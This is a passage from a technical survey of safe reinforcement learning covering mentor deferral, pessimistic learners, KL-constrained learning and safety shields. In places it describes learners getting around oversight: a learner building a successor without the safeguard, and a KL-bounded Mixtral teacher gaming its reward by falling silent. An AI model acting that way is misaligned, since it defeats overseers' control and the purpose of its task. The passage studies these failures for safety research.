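Cohen, Catt and Hutter's alternative is a learner called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It either takes the action with the highest expected reward or defers to a mentor, who then picks the action. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by watching the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. Mentee has to consider longer stretches because it can learn some facts only after the mentor has been in control for a while.

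Information here means the change in Mentee's beliefs. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring at some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount, so the probability of deferring must go to zero. By then, Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy, and it would switch to that policy if it were better than its own. In the long run, Mentee therefore gets at least as much reward as the mentor, even if the mentor isn't an expert.

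An approximation of Mentee ran in a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Because the mentor always avoided the traps, the result is no evidence about mentors who make mistakes about danger.

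The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge. When Mentee acts for reward, it can still generalize badly and destroy itself with an action that it wrongly expects to be good. If the mentor can recognize dangerous actions, they would prefer that the mentor block them, because this interferes less with the learner. But a mentor may not recognize them. For example, a pilot may never perform some fatal sequence of control inputs simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize it when a machine begins it.

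### Pessimism about what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with the actions the learner takes for reward. The learner collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward across these models is highest. At β = 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, whose combined probability is less than 5%.

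A learner this cautious would avoid anything new, so the mentor has to do the exploring. At each step the learner draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It defers if the modelled mentor's value in that world exceeds the learner's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

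The safety theorem depends on a "twin" of the true environment. For any event E that has never happened, such as a drone flying over a crowd, the twin behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the learner has seen can count against the twin, because the two environments are identical up to that point. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models the learner considers, so the worst-case reward after causing E is zero. The learner then chooses another action or defers to the mentor. This works without anyone defining E or thinking of it in advance.

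The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true environment and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% takes β = 0.9999999, and β = 0.99 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period with the mentor in control would raise w. It would not raise c, however, because the evidence never separates the twins. Even with w close to 1, the learner would still need β = 0.99999.

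Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The learner can outperform the mentor. In their example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The learner eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect the learner to outperform human mentors too, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

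### An imagined penalty

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed Golden Handcuffs, a learner whose caution comes from an imagined penalty rather than a worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner also considers environments that can give a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses, although it never receives this reward. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that a new scheme could raise its rewards only slightly and might lead to the large penalty.

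The learner normally follows the "optimizing policy", which has the highest expected reward over everything the learner considers possible. Two triggers give control to a mentor. The first, a safety trigger, applies whenever the expected value of the optimizing policy is −1 or below. Value is a discounted average of rewards, so it lies between −L and 1.

Let p be the probability, according to the learner's beliefs, that rewards will be −L forever from now on. With probability 1 − p something else happens, and this is worth at most 1. The expected value is therefore at most

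(1 − p)·1 + p·(−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, the learner must yield once it assigns permanent disaster a probability of 0.002. It may yield earlier, because the calculation assumes perfect rewards in every other case. If the alternative to disaster were worth 0, a probability of just over 0.001 would be enough.

The second trigger is random, and its purpose is learning. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At step one million with γ = 0.9, a takeover starts on 1% of the learner's steps and lasts about 23 steps, so mentors have control a little under a fifth of the time. With γ = 0.99, takeovers last about 230 steps and mentors have control more than two thirds of the time. The share of time under mentor control goes to zero slowly as t grows.

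The learner can have several mentors, and its regret is measured against the best of them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the sum of the learner's squared shortfalls in value over T steps is at most on the order of T^(2/3) ln T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the learner's current position, so this bound does not protect against traps, and the safety theorem is needed for that.

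The regret bound also grows with the square of L. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which is 6 million times T^(2/3) when L is 999. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum over T steps can't exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until T is above about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Multiplying L by ten multiplies this threshold by about a million. Actual performance may be far better than the bound, but nobody has tested the learner.

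### First occurrences

The safety theorem again uses twins, which now pay −L forever after E. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the optimizing policy never triggers E until a mentor does. When an action would cause E for the first time, the twins make up a large enough share of the learner's beliefs to push the expected value after that action below −1. The optimizing policy acts only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it doesn't choose that action. If the designers trust the mentors never to complete a catastrophic sequence of actions, and a short program could recognize such a sequence, the learner will not complete one either.

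The theorem covers only simple events. An L of 999 is enough for events that take up to nine bits to describe, including the constant C, and nine bits can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Each further bit doubles the required L and roughly quadruples the largest terms in the regret bound, so an event that takes 30 bits requires an L of about a billion.

The guarantee also depends on what the mentors have already done. Suppose the event is driving through a red light, and a mentor does this once on an empty road with no bad result. That observation rules out every twin in which running the first red light brings permanent disaster. Twins in which running the second one does so remain, but they need longer programs and so have less weight. To stop the optimizing policy from causing the second occurrence, the proof needs an L about five times as large as for the first, and for the tenth about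 120 times as large. If L was only just large enough for the first occurrence, one bad act by a mentor removes the guarantee for that kind of act. The learner may also have learned that running red lights saves time.

The guarantee still gives some protection against narrower events. Driving through a red light while someone is crossing is still unprecedented, but a program needs more bits to recognize this event, so covering it requires a larger L. The guarantee is therefore weaker for events similar to a mistake the mentor has already made, where protection is clearly needed.

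Adding more mentors has a similar drawback. The regret bound depends on the best mentor, but the safety theorem depends on the worst, since a bad act by any of them sets a precedent. With γ = 0.9, the random trigger alone gives mentors control for roughly 200,000 of the first million steps. If they make a serious mistake once in every 50,000 of those steps, they will set about four bad precedents. They also take over in situations that other policies created, like a surgeon who inherits a half-finished operation. Ebtekar and Cohen say that whether mentors can stay safe in these conditions needs study.

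### Harmless novelty, computation and successors

The learner cannot distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. If no mentor can reach a given superhuman level of performance, reaching it is an unprecedented event, so a large enough L prevents the learner from doing so. Like Mentee and the learner that considers only the worst case, this learner can outperform a mentor, but only in ways that don't involve a simple event that no mentor has caused.

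Even the passing of time counts as novelty. Reaching step 1,000 is a simple event that has never happened before, and the prior includes environments in which disaster begins at that step. With constants dropped, the theory implies that a learner with an L of 999 defers to the mentor on about its first 37 steps, and one with an L of a billion on about its first two million. On average, the safety trigger applies on at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w) steps in total, where w is again the initial probability of the true environment. For an environment with a 100-bit program, an L of 999 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 690,000 steps.

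No computer can run the learner exactly, because the learner weighs all computable environments and cannot always determine when its safety trigger applies. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest restricting it to events that a program can check quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. They hope neural networks could approximate the method. The proofs would not cover such an approximation unless it also kept enough weight on the twins, and nothing in ordinary training would make a network do this.

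The learner might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original learner might be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor could count as an unprecedented event, but only if a short enough program can detect it, and useful software that acts on its own may be hard to distinguish from other software.

### Staying close to an imitation of the mentor

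A more practical idea is to let the learner seek reward but keep its behaviour statistically close to that of a trusted mentor. Developers have trained many language models in this way. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the learner's behaviour of

ln(learner's probability / reference probability).

The learner's policy can diverge from the reference policy only up to a limit, measured in nats. If the reference policy takes some course of action with probability q, a learner that always takes it diverges by ln(1/q) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the learner always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 times. If the reference policy never does something, doing it makes the divergence infinite, so any finite limit rules it out.

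In practice the reference is usually an imitation of the mentor, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this weakens the protection. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button, but the imitation is uncertain and gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. A learner that presses it 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the mentor. Training the imitation to give high probability to what the mentor does doesn't ensure that it gives zero probability to what the mentor would never do.

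The main theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitation of the mentor, whose hypotheses include every computable account of the mentor's behavior. One account is that the mentor acts normally until some event E and pursues maximal reward afterwards. If E has never happened, the data provide no evidence against this account. When E first occurs, the learner can therefore switch to almost optimal reward-seeking for a small penalty in nats, even if the mentor would never act that way. The penalty depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the event. Golden Handcuffs defers to the mentor in new situations because its prior keeps such possibilities open, but a learner constrained to stay close to an imitation can exploit them.

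More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This would do no harm if the reward perfectly measured what people want, but if the reward is slightly wrong, the highest-scoring behaviour may be bad.

They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The learner played a teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic classifier. An untouched copy of Mixtral served as the reference. When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference over a whole conversation, the learner learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides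 had been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the learner shifted only partway toward this behavior. A second language model, acting as judge, chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat learner in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat learner in 84.7%.

The silent teacher is a bad result but not a catastrophe. The experiment didn't test whether the best policies for a flawed reward are usually simple, which the theory also requires. But it shows that a small average divergence per word can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the 20-nat learner was silent for a larger share of its turns, because the switch to silence added to the divergence only once and the learner then had more time to benefit from it.

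Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitation that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitation brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 10%, and asks the mentor for help with probability 30%. If the true model is in the set, the imitation never gives an action more probability than the mentor would, so a learner that stays within its budget relative to the imitation also stays within it relative to the mentor.

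The cube of the probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so the probability tends to zero. It could still fall only slightly faster than t^(−1/3), which would mean on the order of 15,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several models together but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all of the models might leave out the same possibility.

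Even with a perfect imitation of the mentor, the learner can repeat a mentor's mistake far more often than the mentor would. If a mentor does something disastrous once in 22,000 conversations and the flawed reward favours it, a learner with a budget of 10 nats can do it in every conversation.

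## Shields computed from a known model

The learners in these theorems have to infer from a mentor's behaviour which actions are dangerous. Sometimes engineers know enough about an environment to calculate this before learning starts, and a shield can then block those actions. Unlike a human mentor, a shield never gets tired and always blocks the same actions in the same situation. Its weakness is that it needs someone to write a correct model of the environment.

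Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in other computer systems (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

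### From a rule to a game

The first step is to write the rule in temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "one second later". The part about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A standard algorithm turns such a rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads each action and observation and moves to an error state when they break the rule. For this rule, its states must record the valve's setting and how many more seconds the valve must stay in that setting.

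A second automaton models the tank. The level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while the valve is closed and rises by 0 to 2 while it is open. The model needs no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because the heater doesn't affect the rule.

Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. In each turn the learner picks a valve setting and the environment picks any change in level that the model allows. The learner loses if the rule is ever broken. The environment counts as an opponent, so an unlikely sequence of events matters as much as a common one.

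### Removing the dangerous states

It isn't enough to block the last action before an accident. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield has to find every state from which the learner could be forced to break the rule. Let D₀ be the set of states that already break it. Each round then adds more states:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action, some possible next state is in Dᵢ}.

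The number of states is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing and the computation stops. From any remaining state, the learner has an action that keeps it among the remaining states whatever the environment does.

With levels rounded to whole litres, the tank is simple enough to solve by hand. Levels from 1 to 99 satisfy the rule.

| Valve | Seconds it must still keep this setting | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 | Safe levels |
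|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3–99 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 | none | 2–99 |
| Open | 2 | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 1–95 |
| Open | 1 | 98, 99 | none | 1–97 |
| Open or closed | 0 | none | none | 1–99 |

Round 1 removes the state in which the level is 1 litre and the valve must stay closed for another second, because the tank may run dry. Round 2 removes the state in which the level is 2 litres and the valve must stay closed for another two seconds, because it can lead to the state removed in round 1. Round 3 removes nothing, so the computation ends.

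The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is safe. Closing the valve at 4 litres leads at worst to 3 litres with two seconds to go, which is safe. Closing it at 3 litres can lead to 2, which is unsafe. Opening the valve is safe up to 93 litres, because as much as six litres may flow in over three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same limits, 4 and 93.

For a 7-litre tank whose level must stay between 1 and 6 litres, the rounds continue until no states are left. Opening the valve could add six litres, which is too much even at the lowest level, and keeping it closed could eventually empty the tank. The engineers therefore learn that no shield exists for this tank before they build anything.

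### Offering actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. In preemptive shielding, also called pre-shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, also called post-shielding, the learner chooses any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

Offering a list of safe actions leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list that changes at every step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that several popular algorithms have versions that accept one. Correcting unsafe actions works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. However, the shield may substitute an arbitrary safe action that suits the task badly. To reduce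 this problem, the learner can send a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the first safe one.

The learner also needs a rule for what to record when the shield corrects it. Suppose it proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, and the reward is 0.8. The learner records 0.8 for keeping the valve closed, the action actually taken. Alshiekh and colleagues give two options for the proposed action, opening the valve. The learner can record a penalty, say −1, and so learn that the action is unsafe without ever trying it. Or it can record 0.8 for that action too, but then it has no reason to stop proposing it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

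The penalty can fail to fully prepare a learner to act without a shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners to play a two-player version of the game Snake, with a shield that limited the risk of a collision. They then removed the shield for 1,000 games. In the version that rewarded risky play, a learner trained without a shield won 870 games and one trained with a shield but no penalties won 698. Two learners trained with a shield and penalized 100 points for each blocked action won 776 and 741. With a shield in place, all four won between 906 and 925.

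### What the shield guarantees

The shield guarantees safety and maximal permissiveness. Safety means that if the starting state is safe and the environment does only what the model allows, no learner behind the shield can break the rule, and the learner always has at least one permitted action. Maximal permissiveness means that the shield never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states both properties as a theorem when the tolerated risk is zero. It also proves that no method can always provide both when the tolerated risk is above zero but below one.

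Safety follows from the rounds, since the learner starts in a safe state and every permitted action leads to another safe state. To prove permissiveness, Alshiekh and colleagues take any blocked action and construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action has some chance of leading to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. The shield has to block the action because this environment could be the real one.

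How permissive a shield is therefore depends on the model. If the real inlet never lets in more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it. A cruder model is easier to write and to defend, but the resulting shield blocks some good actions.

A shield doesn't limit the learner to a mentor's level of skill, because the learner isn't imitating anyone. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will, with a shield, converge to the best policy the shield allows, provided that the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule and the learner can observe the shield's internal state.

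### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. Where they report computation times, computing a shield took two seconds or less on a desktop computer. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. In the larger grid, the only learner to find the best route sent the shield three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

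A simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield it learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, all the learners reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score.

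These results show that shields can speed up learning even though they block some actions. They are weaker evidence about safety, since the theorem already rules out violations when the model is correct. The model was exact in both grids. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen.

### Hazards missing from the model

The car's shield is computed from a model that includes walls but not pedestrians. If a pedestrian stepped into the road, the shield would permit the car to drive straight on, and nothing in the computation would indicate a problem.

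A different failure occurs when the environment visibly does something that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the game as won from then on and call the resulting state a "paradise state". Every action in that state leads to a win, so the shield permits them all. This makes sense for the proof, which only covers environments that fit the model. But if a burst pipe raised the tank from 90 to 94 litres in one second, the shield would stop protecting it just when it was most likely to overflow. A real system needs an alarm or a backup controller at this point.

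Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how shields perform when an assumption fails. In one test, a pump must run after the water in a mine gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. A shield enforcing both rules had a success rate of 100% in training and 0% in tests where the two did occur together. In a Seaquest test where oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level, the ordinary shield's success rate also fell from 100% to 0%.

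Their remedy is a program that checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the learner, weakens the assumption, and weakens the rules too if no shield could otherwise satisfy them. It then computes a new shield. This restored the success rate to 100% in both tests. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane, so the water may stay high for a while. The mine's success rate is measured against this weaker rule.

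Repairing a shield is better than letting it stop working, but the repair begins only after an assumption has failed, which is too late if that first failure is a catastrophe. The checker also compares only the variables that the engineers included, so a fire that affects neither the water gauge nor the methane sensor would not trigger a repair.

### Misread states

A shield with a perfect model can still allow an unsafe action if its estimate of the current state is wrong. Suppose the tank's gauge reads two litres low. At 95 litres it shows 93, so the shield lets the learner open the valve, and the level may reach 101.

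The natural fix is to permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. If the gauge may be off by two litres in either direction, the shield should permit opening the valve only up to a reading of 91. But in a small tank, this rule can forbid every action. Suppose a 10-litre tank must stay between 1 and 9 litres, and its valve is closed and free to open. At a reading of 3, the true level could be 1 litre, so keeping the valve closed may empty the tank, or it could be 5 litres, so opening the valve may cause an overflow.

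Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found the same trade-off in a simulation of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A small robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft, and a neural network assigned each image to one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Their method produces a set of combinations that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits only actions that are safe for every combination in the set. With the probability set at 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. Raising the probability to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the robot was left with no permitted action so often that it completed fewer runs than with the best-guess shield.

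The 95% applies to each image separately. If errors are independent, the chance of no miss in 30 steps is 21%, although many misses would do no harm. The figure also depends on the robot encountering the same mix of states as in the calibration images, but the shield changes this mix by changing where the robot goes.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this second problem by estimating how often the camera makes each error in each true state, which doesn't depend on how often the robot visits that state. Since the estimates come from limited data, the method gives each error rate a range. It then tracks every belief about the current state that fits these ranges and the readings so far, and permits an action only if that action is likely enough to be safe under all of these beliefs. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the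 largest test model, and a faster version based on sampling lacks that guarantee. Fog could also push the error rates outside their ranges if the labelled images were all taken in clear weather.

### Wrong rules and unsafe starts

The solver takes the rule as given. If an engineer typed two seconds instead of three as the minimum time between valve changes, the limits would come out as 3 and 95 litres, and the proof of safety would be just as valid. The valve would wear out early, and the shield would never record a violation.

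Computing a shield can reveal some mistakes in the rule. When Georgescu and colleagues added the requirement that high water in the mine must always clear eventually, the solver showed that no shield could meet the whole rule, because methane might stay forever. They had to assume that the methane disappears often enough, for two steps at a time, to let the pump work. This check is useful because it makes engineers write down assumptions that might otherwise stay hidden, but it misses wrong rules that can be satisfied.

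A shield can't help from a state that is already dangerous. If the tank is at 97 litres and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, obeying that rule may make an overflow unavoidable. The sensible response is to close the valve early and accept some wear. The game doesn't encode this preference, because an overflow and an early valve change lead to the same error state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. The shield's guarantee doesn't cover the fallback, even if it is the best option.

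### Models too large to solve

The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the game's size, but that size grows very quickly. A drone with 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds along each of three axes has 8 billion states. Adding a second drone raises the total to 6.4 × 10¹⁹. According to the review, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

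Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the tank's heater. This takes judgement, because if they leave out a feature that does matter, the shield can't detect the hazards that depend on it.

Another way to reduce computation is to look only a limited number of steps ahead. In the Snake experiments, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues computed the shield during play, for the positions the snakes could soon reach. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. An earlier method that computed everything in advance had needed about six hours to look 10 steps ahead in a similar game. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used the Atari emulator as the model and searched a limited number of steps ahead in it. They wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games, found that the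 best available learners broke most of them, and made the learners safer overall. Neither method guarantees safety indefinitely, because an action can look safe for 17 steps and still make a crash inevitable on the 18th.

### Current tools

Shields are still rare in practice. According to the review, researchers first used them mainly in computer games and have only recently applied them to robotics and autonomous driving. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes this to hard-to-use tools and the difficulty of writing models. Pranger and Könighofer's own shield-building program, Tempest, ran from the command line, and users had to connect its output to their learning software by hand.

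TempestPy builds a shield from within the Python code that trains the learner. MiniGridSafe provides small grid worlds with hazards such as slippery tiles and hostile opponents, and a single command generates the model from the description of the grid. In one test, a learner had to reach a goal while an opponent tried to catch it, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded learner quickly learned the task and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded learner never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training.

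MiniGridSafe makes shields much easier to try out, and its models are readable enough to teach people how to write their own. But the model and the grid come from the same description, so they always match, and tests in MiniGridSafe can't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong. In other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates the learner's observations into the model's states. A mistake in that function gives the shield the wrong state, as a faulty gauge would. Tempest also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

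## Shields when outcomes are random or the model is learned

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent, like the water tank's, is of little use when every action carries some small risk. Suppose a gust has a tiny probability of pushing a drone into a building wherever it flies. No state then counts as safe, so no shield exists. If a few actions carry no risk, the shield permits only those. In a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that such a "classical" shield allowed only 2% of the actions of a policy trained purely for reward.

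The obvious remedy is to tolerate a small probability of a violation, up to a limit of, say, 5%. Engineers give each outcome in the model a probability, which turns the model into a Markov decision process. The limit is hard to enforce because it applies to the whole run, while a shield decides on one action at a time.

### The delta-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available. Let v(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the learner takes action a in state s and makes the safest possible choices from then on. A delta-shield permits the action if

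δ · v(s, a) ≤ the lowest v(s, b) of any action b.

At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at δ = 0 it permits everything, and at δ = 0.5 it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk. It always permits the safest action, so the learner always has an action available, however dangerous its situation. A drawback of using a ratio is that if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. An additive version, which Heck and colleagues also tested, avoids this by permitting a fixed amount of extra risk.

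Jansen and colleagues tried the method on Pac-Man. They estimated how the ghosts move from games in small mazes and computed each action's risk over the next ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. With four, it won none either way, because the ghosts could slowly surround Pac-Man and the shield's ten-step horizon was too short to prevent this. In a simulated warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

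These are large improvements, but a delta-shield doesn't enforce any overall limit on risk. The value v(s, a) is correct only if the learner makes the safest choices later, and nothing makes it do so. Heck and colleagues give a small example, which one can picture as a robot on a mountain path with a 20% limit on the risk of a fall. The robot passes two forks, each with a safe route and a shortcut that has a 10% risk, and then has to cross a bridge with an unavoidable 10% risk.

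| Route | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 10% |
| One shortcut | 19% |
| Both shortcuts | 27.1% |

At either fork, the shortcut has a value of 0.19 and the safe route 0.10. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut both times, and the robot exceeds the limit. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot skipped the first, but a delta-shield uses only the current state, so it can't take the earlier choice into account. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They mention a stricter rule that would assume the worst possible later choices, but it could leave the learner with no permitted action.

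### The impossibility theorem

A shield with a memory can handle the mountain path, but even with a memory, no shield can guarantee both safety and maximal permissiveness when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state counterexample.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. If a policy uses the fatal exit in either the left room or the right room, but not both, the robot dies half the time, which is within the limit. If a policy uses the fatal exit in both rooms, the robot always dies, which exceeds the limit.

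Now the robot is in the left room and heads for the fatal exit. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the left-only policy, which is safe. If the shield permits the move, it must block the fatal exit in the right room, and so it interferes with the right-only policy, which is also safe. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which the shield never observes.

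The same problem arises at any other limit, including more realistic ones than 0.5. Suppose the limit is 1%, half a percent of runs fail at the start whatever the robot does, and another 1% of runs lead to the coin toss. One fatal exit brings the total risk to exactly 1%, and two bring it to 1.5%.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield can't observe the situations that didn't arise, it has to assume something about them. The optimistic shield assumes that the learner would have made the safest choices there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the learner has taken. Each choice adds

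(probability of reaching this point) × (increase in the lowest achievable risk).

The shield blocks any choice that would raise the total above the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. On the mountain path, this threshold is 0.10. The first shortcut adds 0.09 and the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. In the coin toss, though, the fatal exit adds 0.5 in whichever room the robot enters, which is exactly the amount allowed. The optimistic shield therefore lets through the policy that always dies, although it never interferes with a safe policy.

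The pessimistic shield assumes that the learner would have made the most dangerous choice in every situation that didn't arise. It permits extra risk only after the learner has made enough cautious choices to offset that assumed risk. The shield is always safe, but it blocks the fatal exit in both rooms, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

A saturated shield is safe and can't permit any other policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin toss, one saturated shield permits the fatal exit only in the left room, and another permits it only in the right room. A third permits it with a probability of up to 30% in the left room and 70% in the right. None of these is more permissive than the others, so someone has to decide where the learner may take risks. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't give an algorithm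 for computing one.

They instead approach one step by step, using a log of decisions. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. For each logged decision and the history that led to it, the program calculates the highest risk that any policy could cause if the shield permitted that decision too. If this risk is within the limit, the program adds the decision to those the shield permits. The order matters because decisions permitted early use up some of the allowed risk and may leave too little for more useful ones later.

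The program can also build the shield during operation, as long as it adds permissions only between episodes. Adding them during an episode would break the guarantee, even though each successive shield is safe. In the coin-toss example, the program would permit the fatal exit in whichever room the robot had just entered, so the robot would always die.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. In the smaller drone task, with a limit of 20%, a policy trained only for reward gave these results:

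| Shield | Risk of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive delta-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

In the power management problem, the delta-shield had no effect on a similar policy, whose risk stayed at 47.9% whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. The new shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more actions than the other safe shields. They helped little with a drone that acted at random. With a limit of 20%, the two versions with memory allowed 72.2% of its actions, the same share as the classical shield, probably because a random policy seldom repeats a history, so permissions tied to exact histories rarely apply again. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second,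 so computation was not a serious obstacle. But all of these shields need the exact probability of every outcome, which engineers rarely have.

### Budgets of risk

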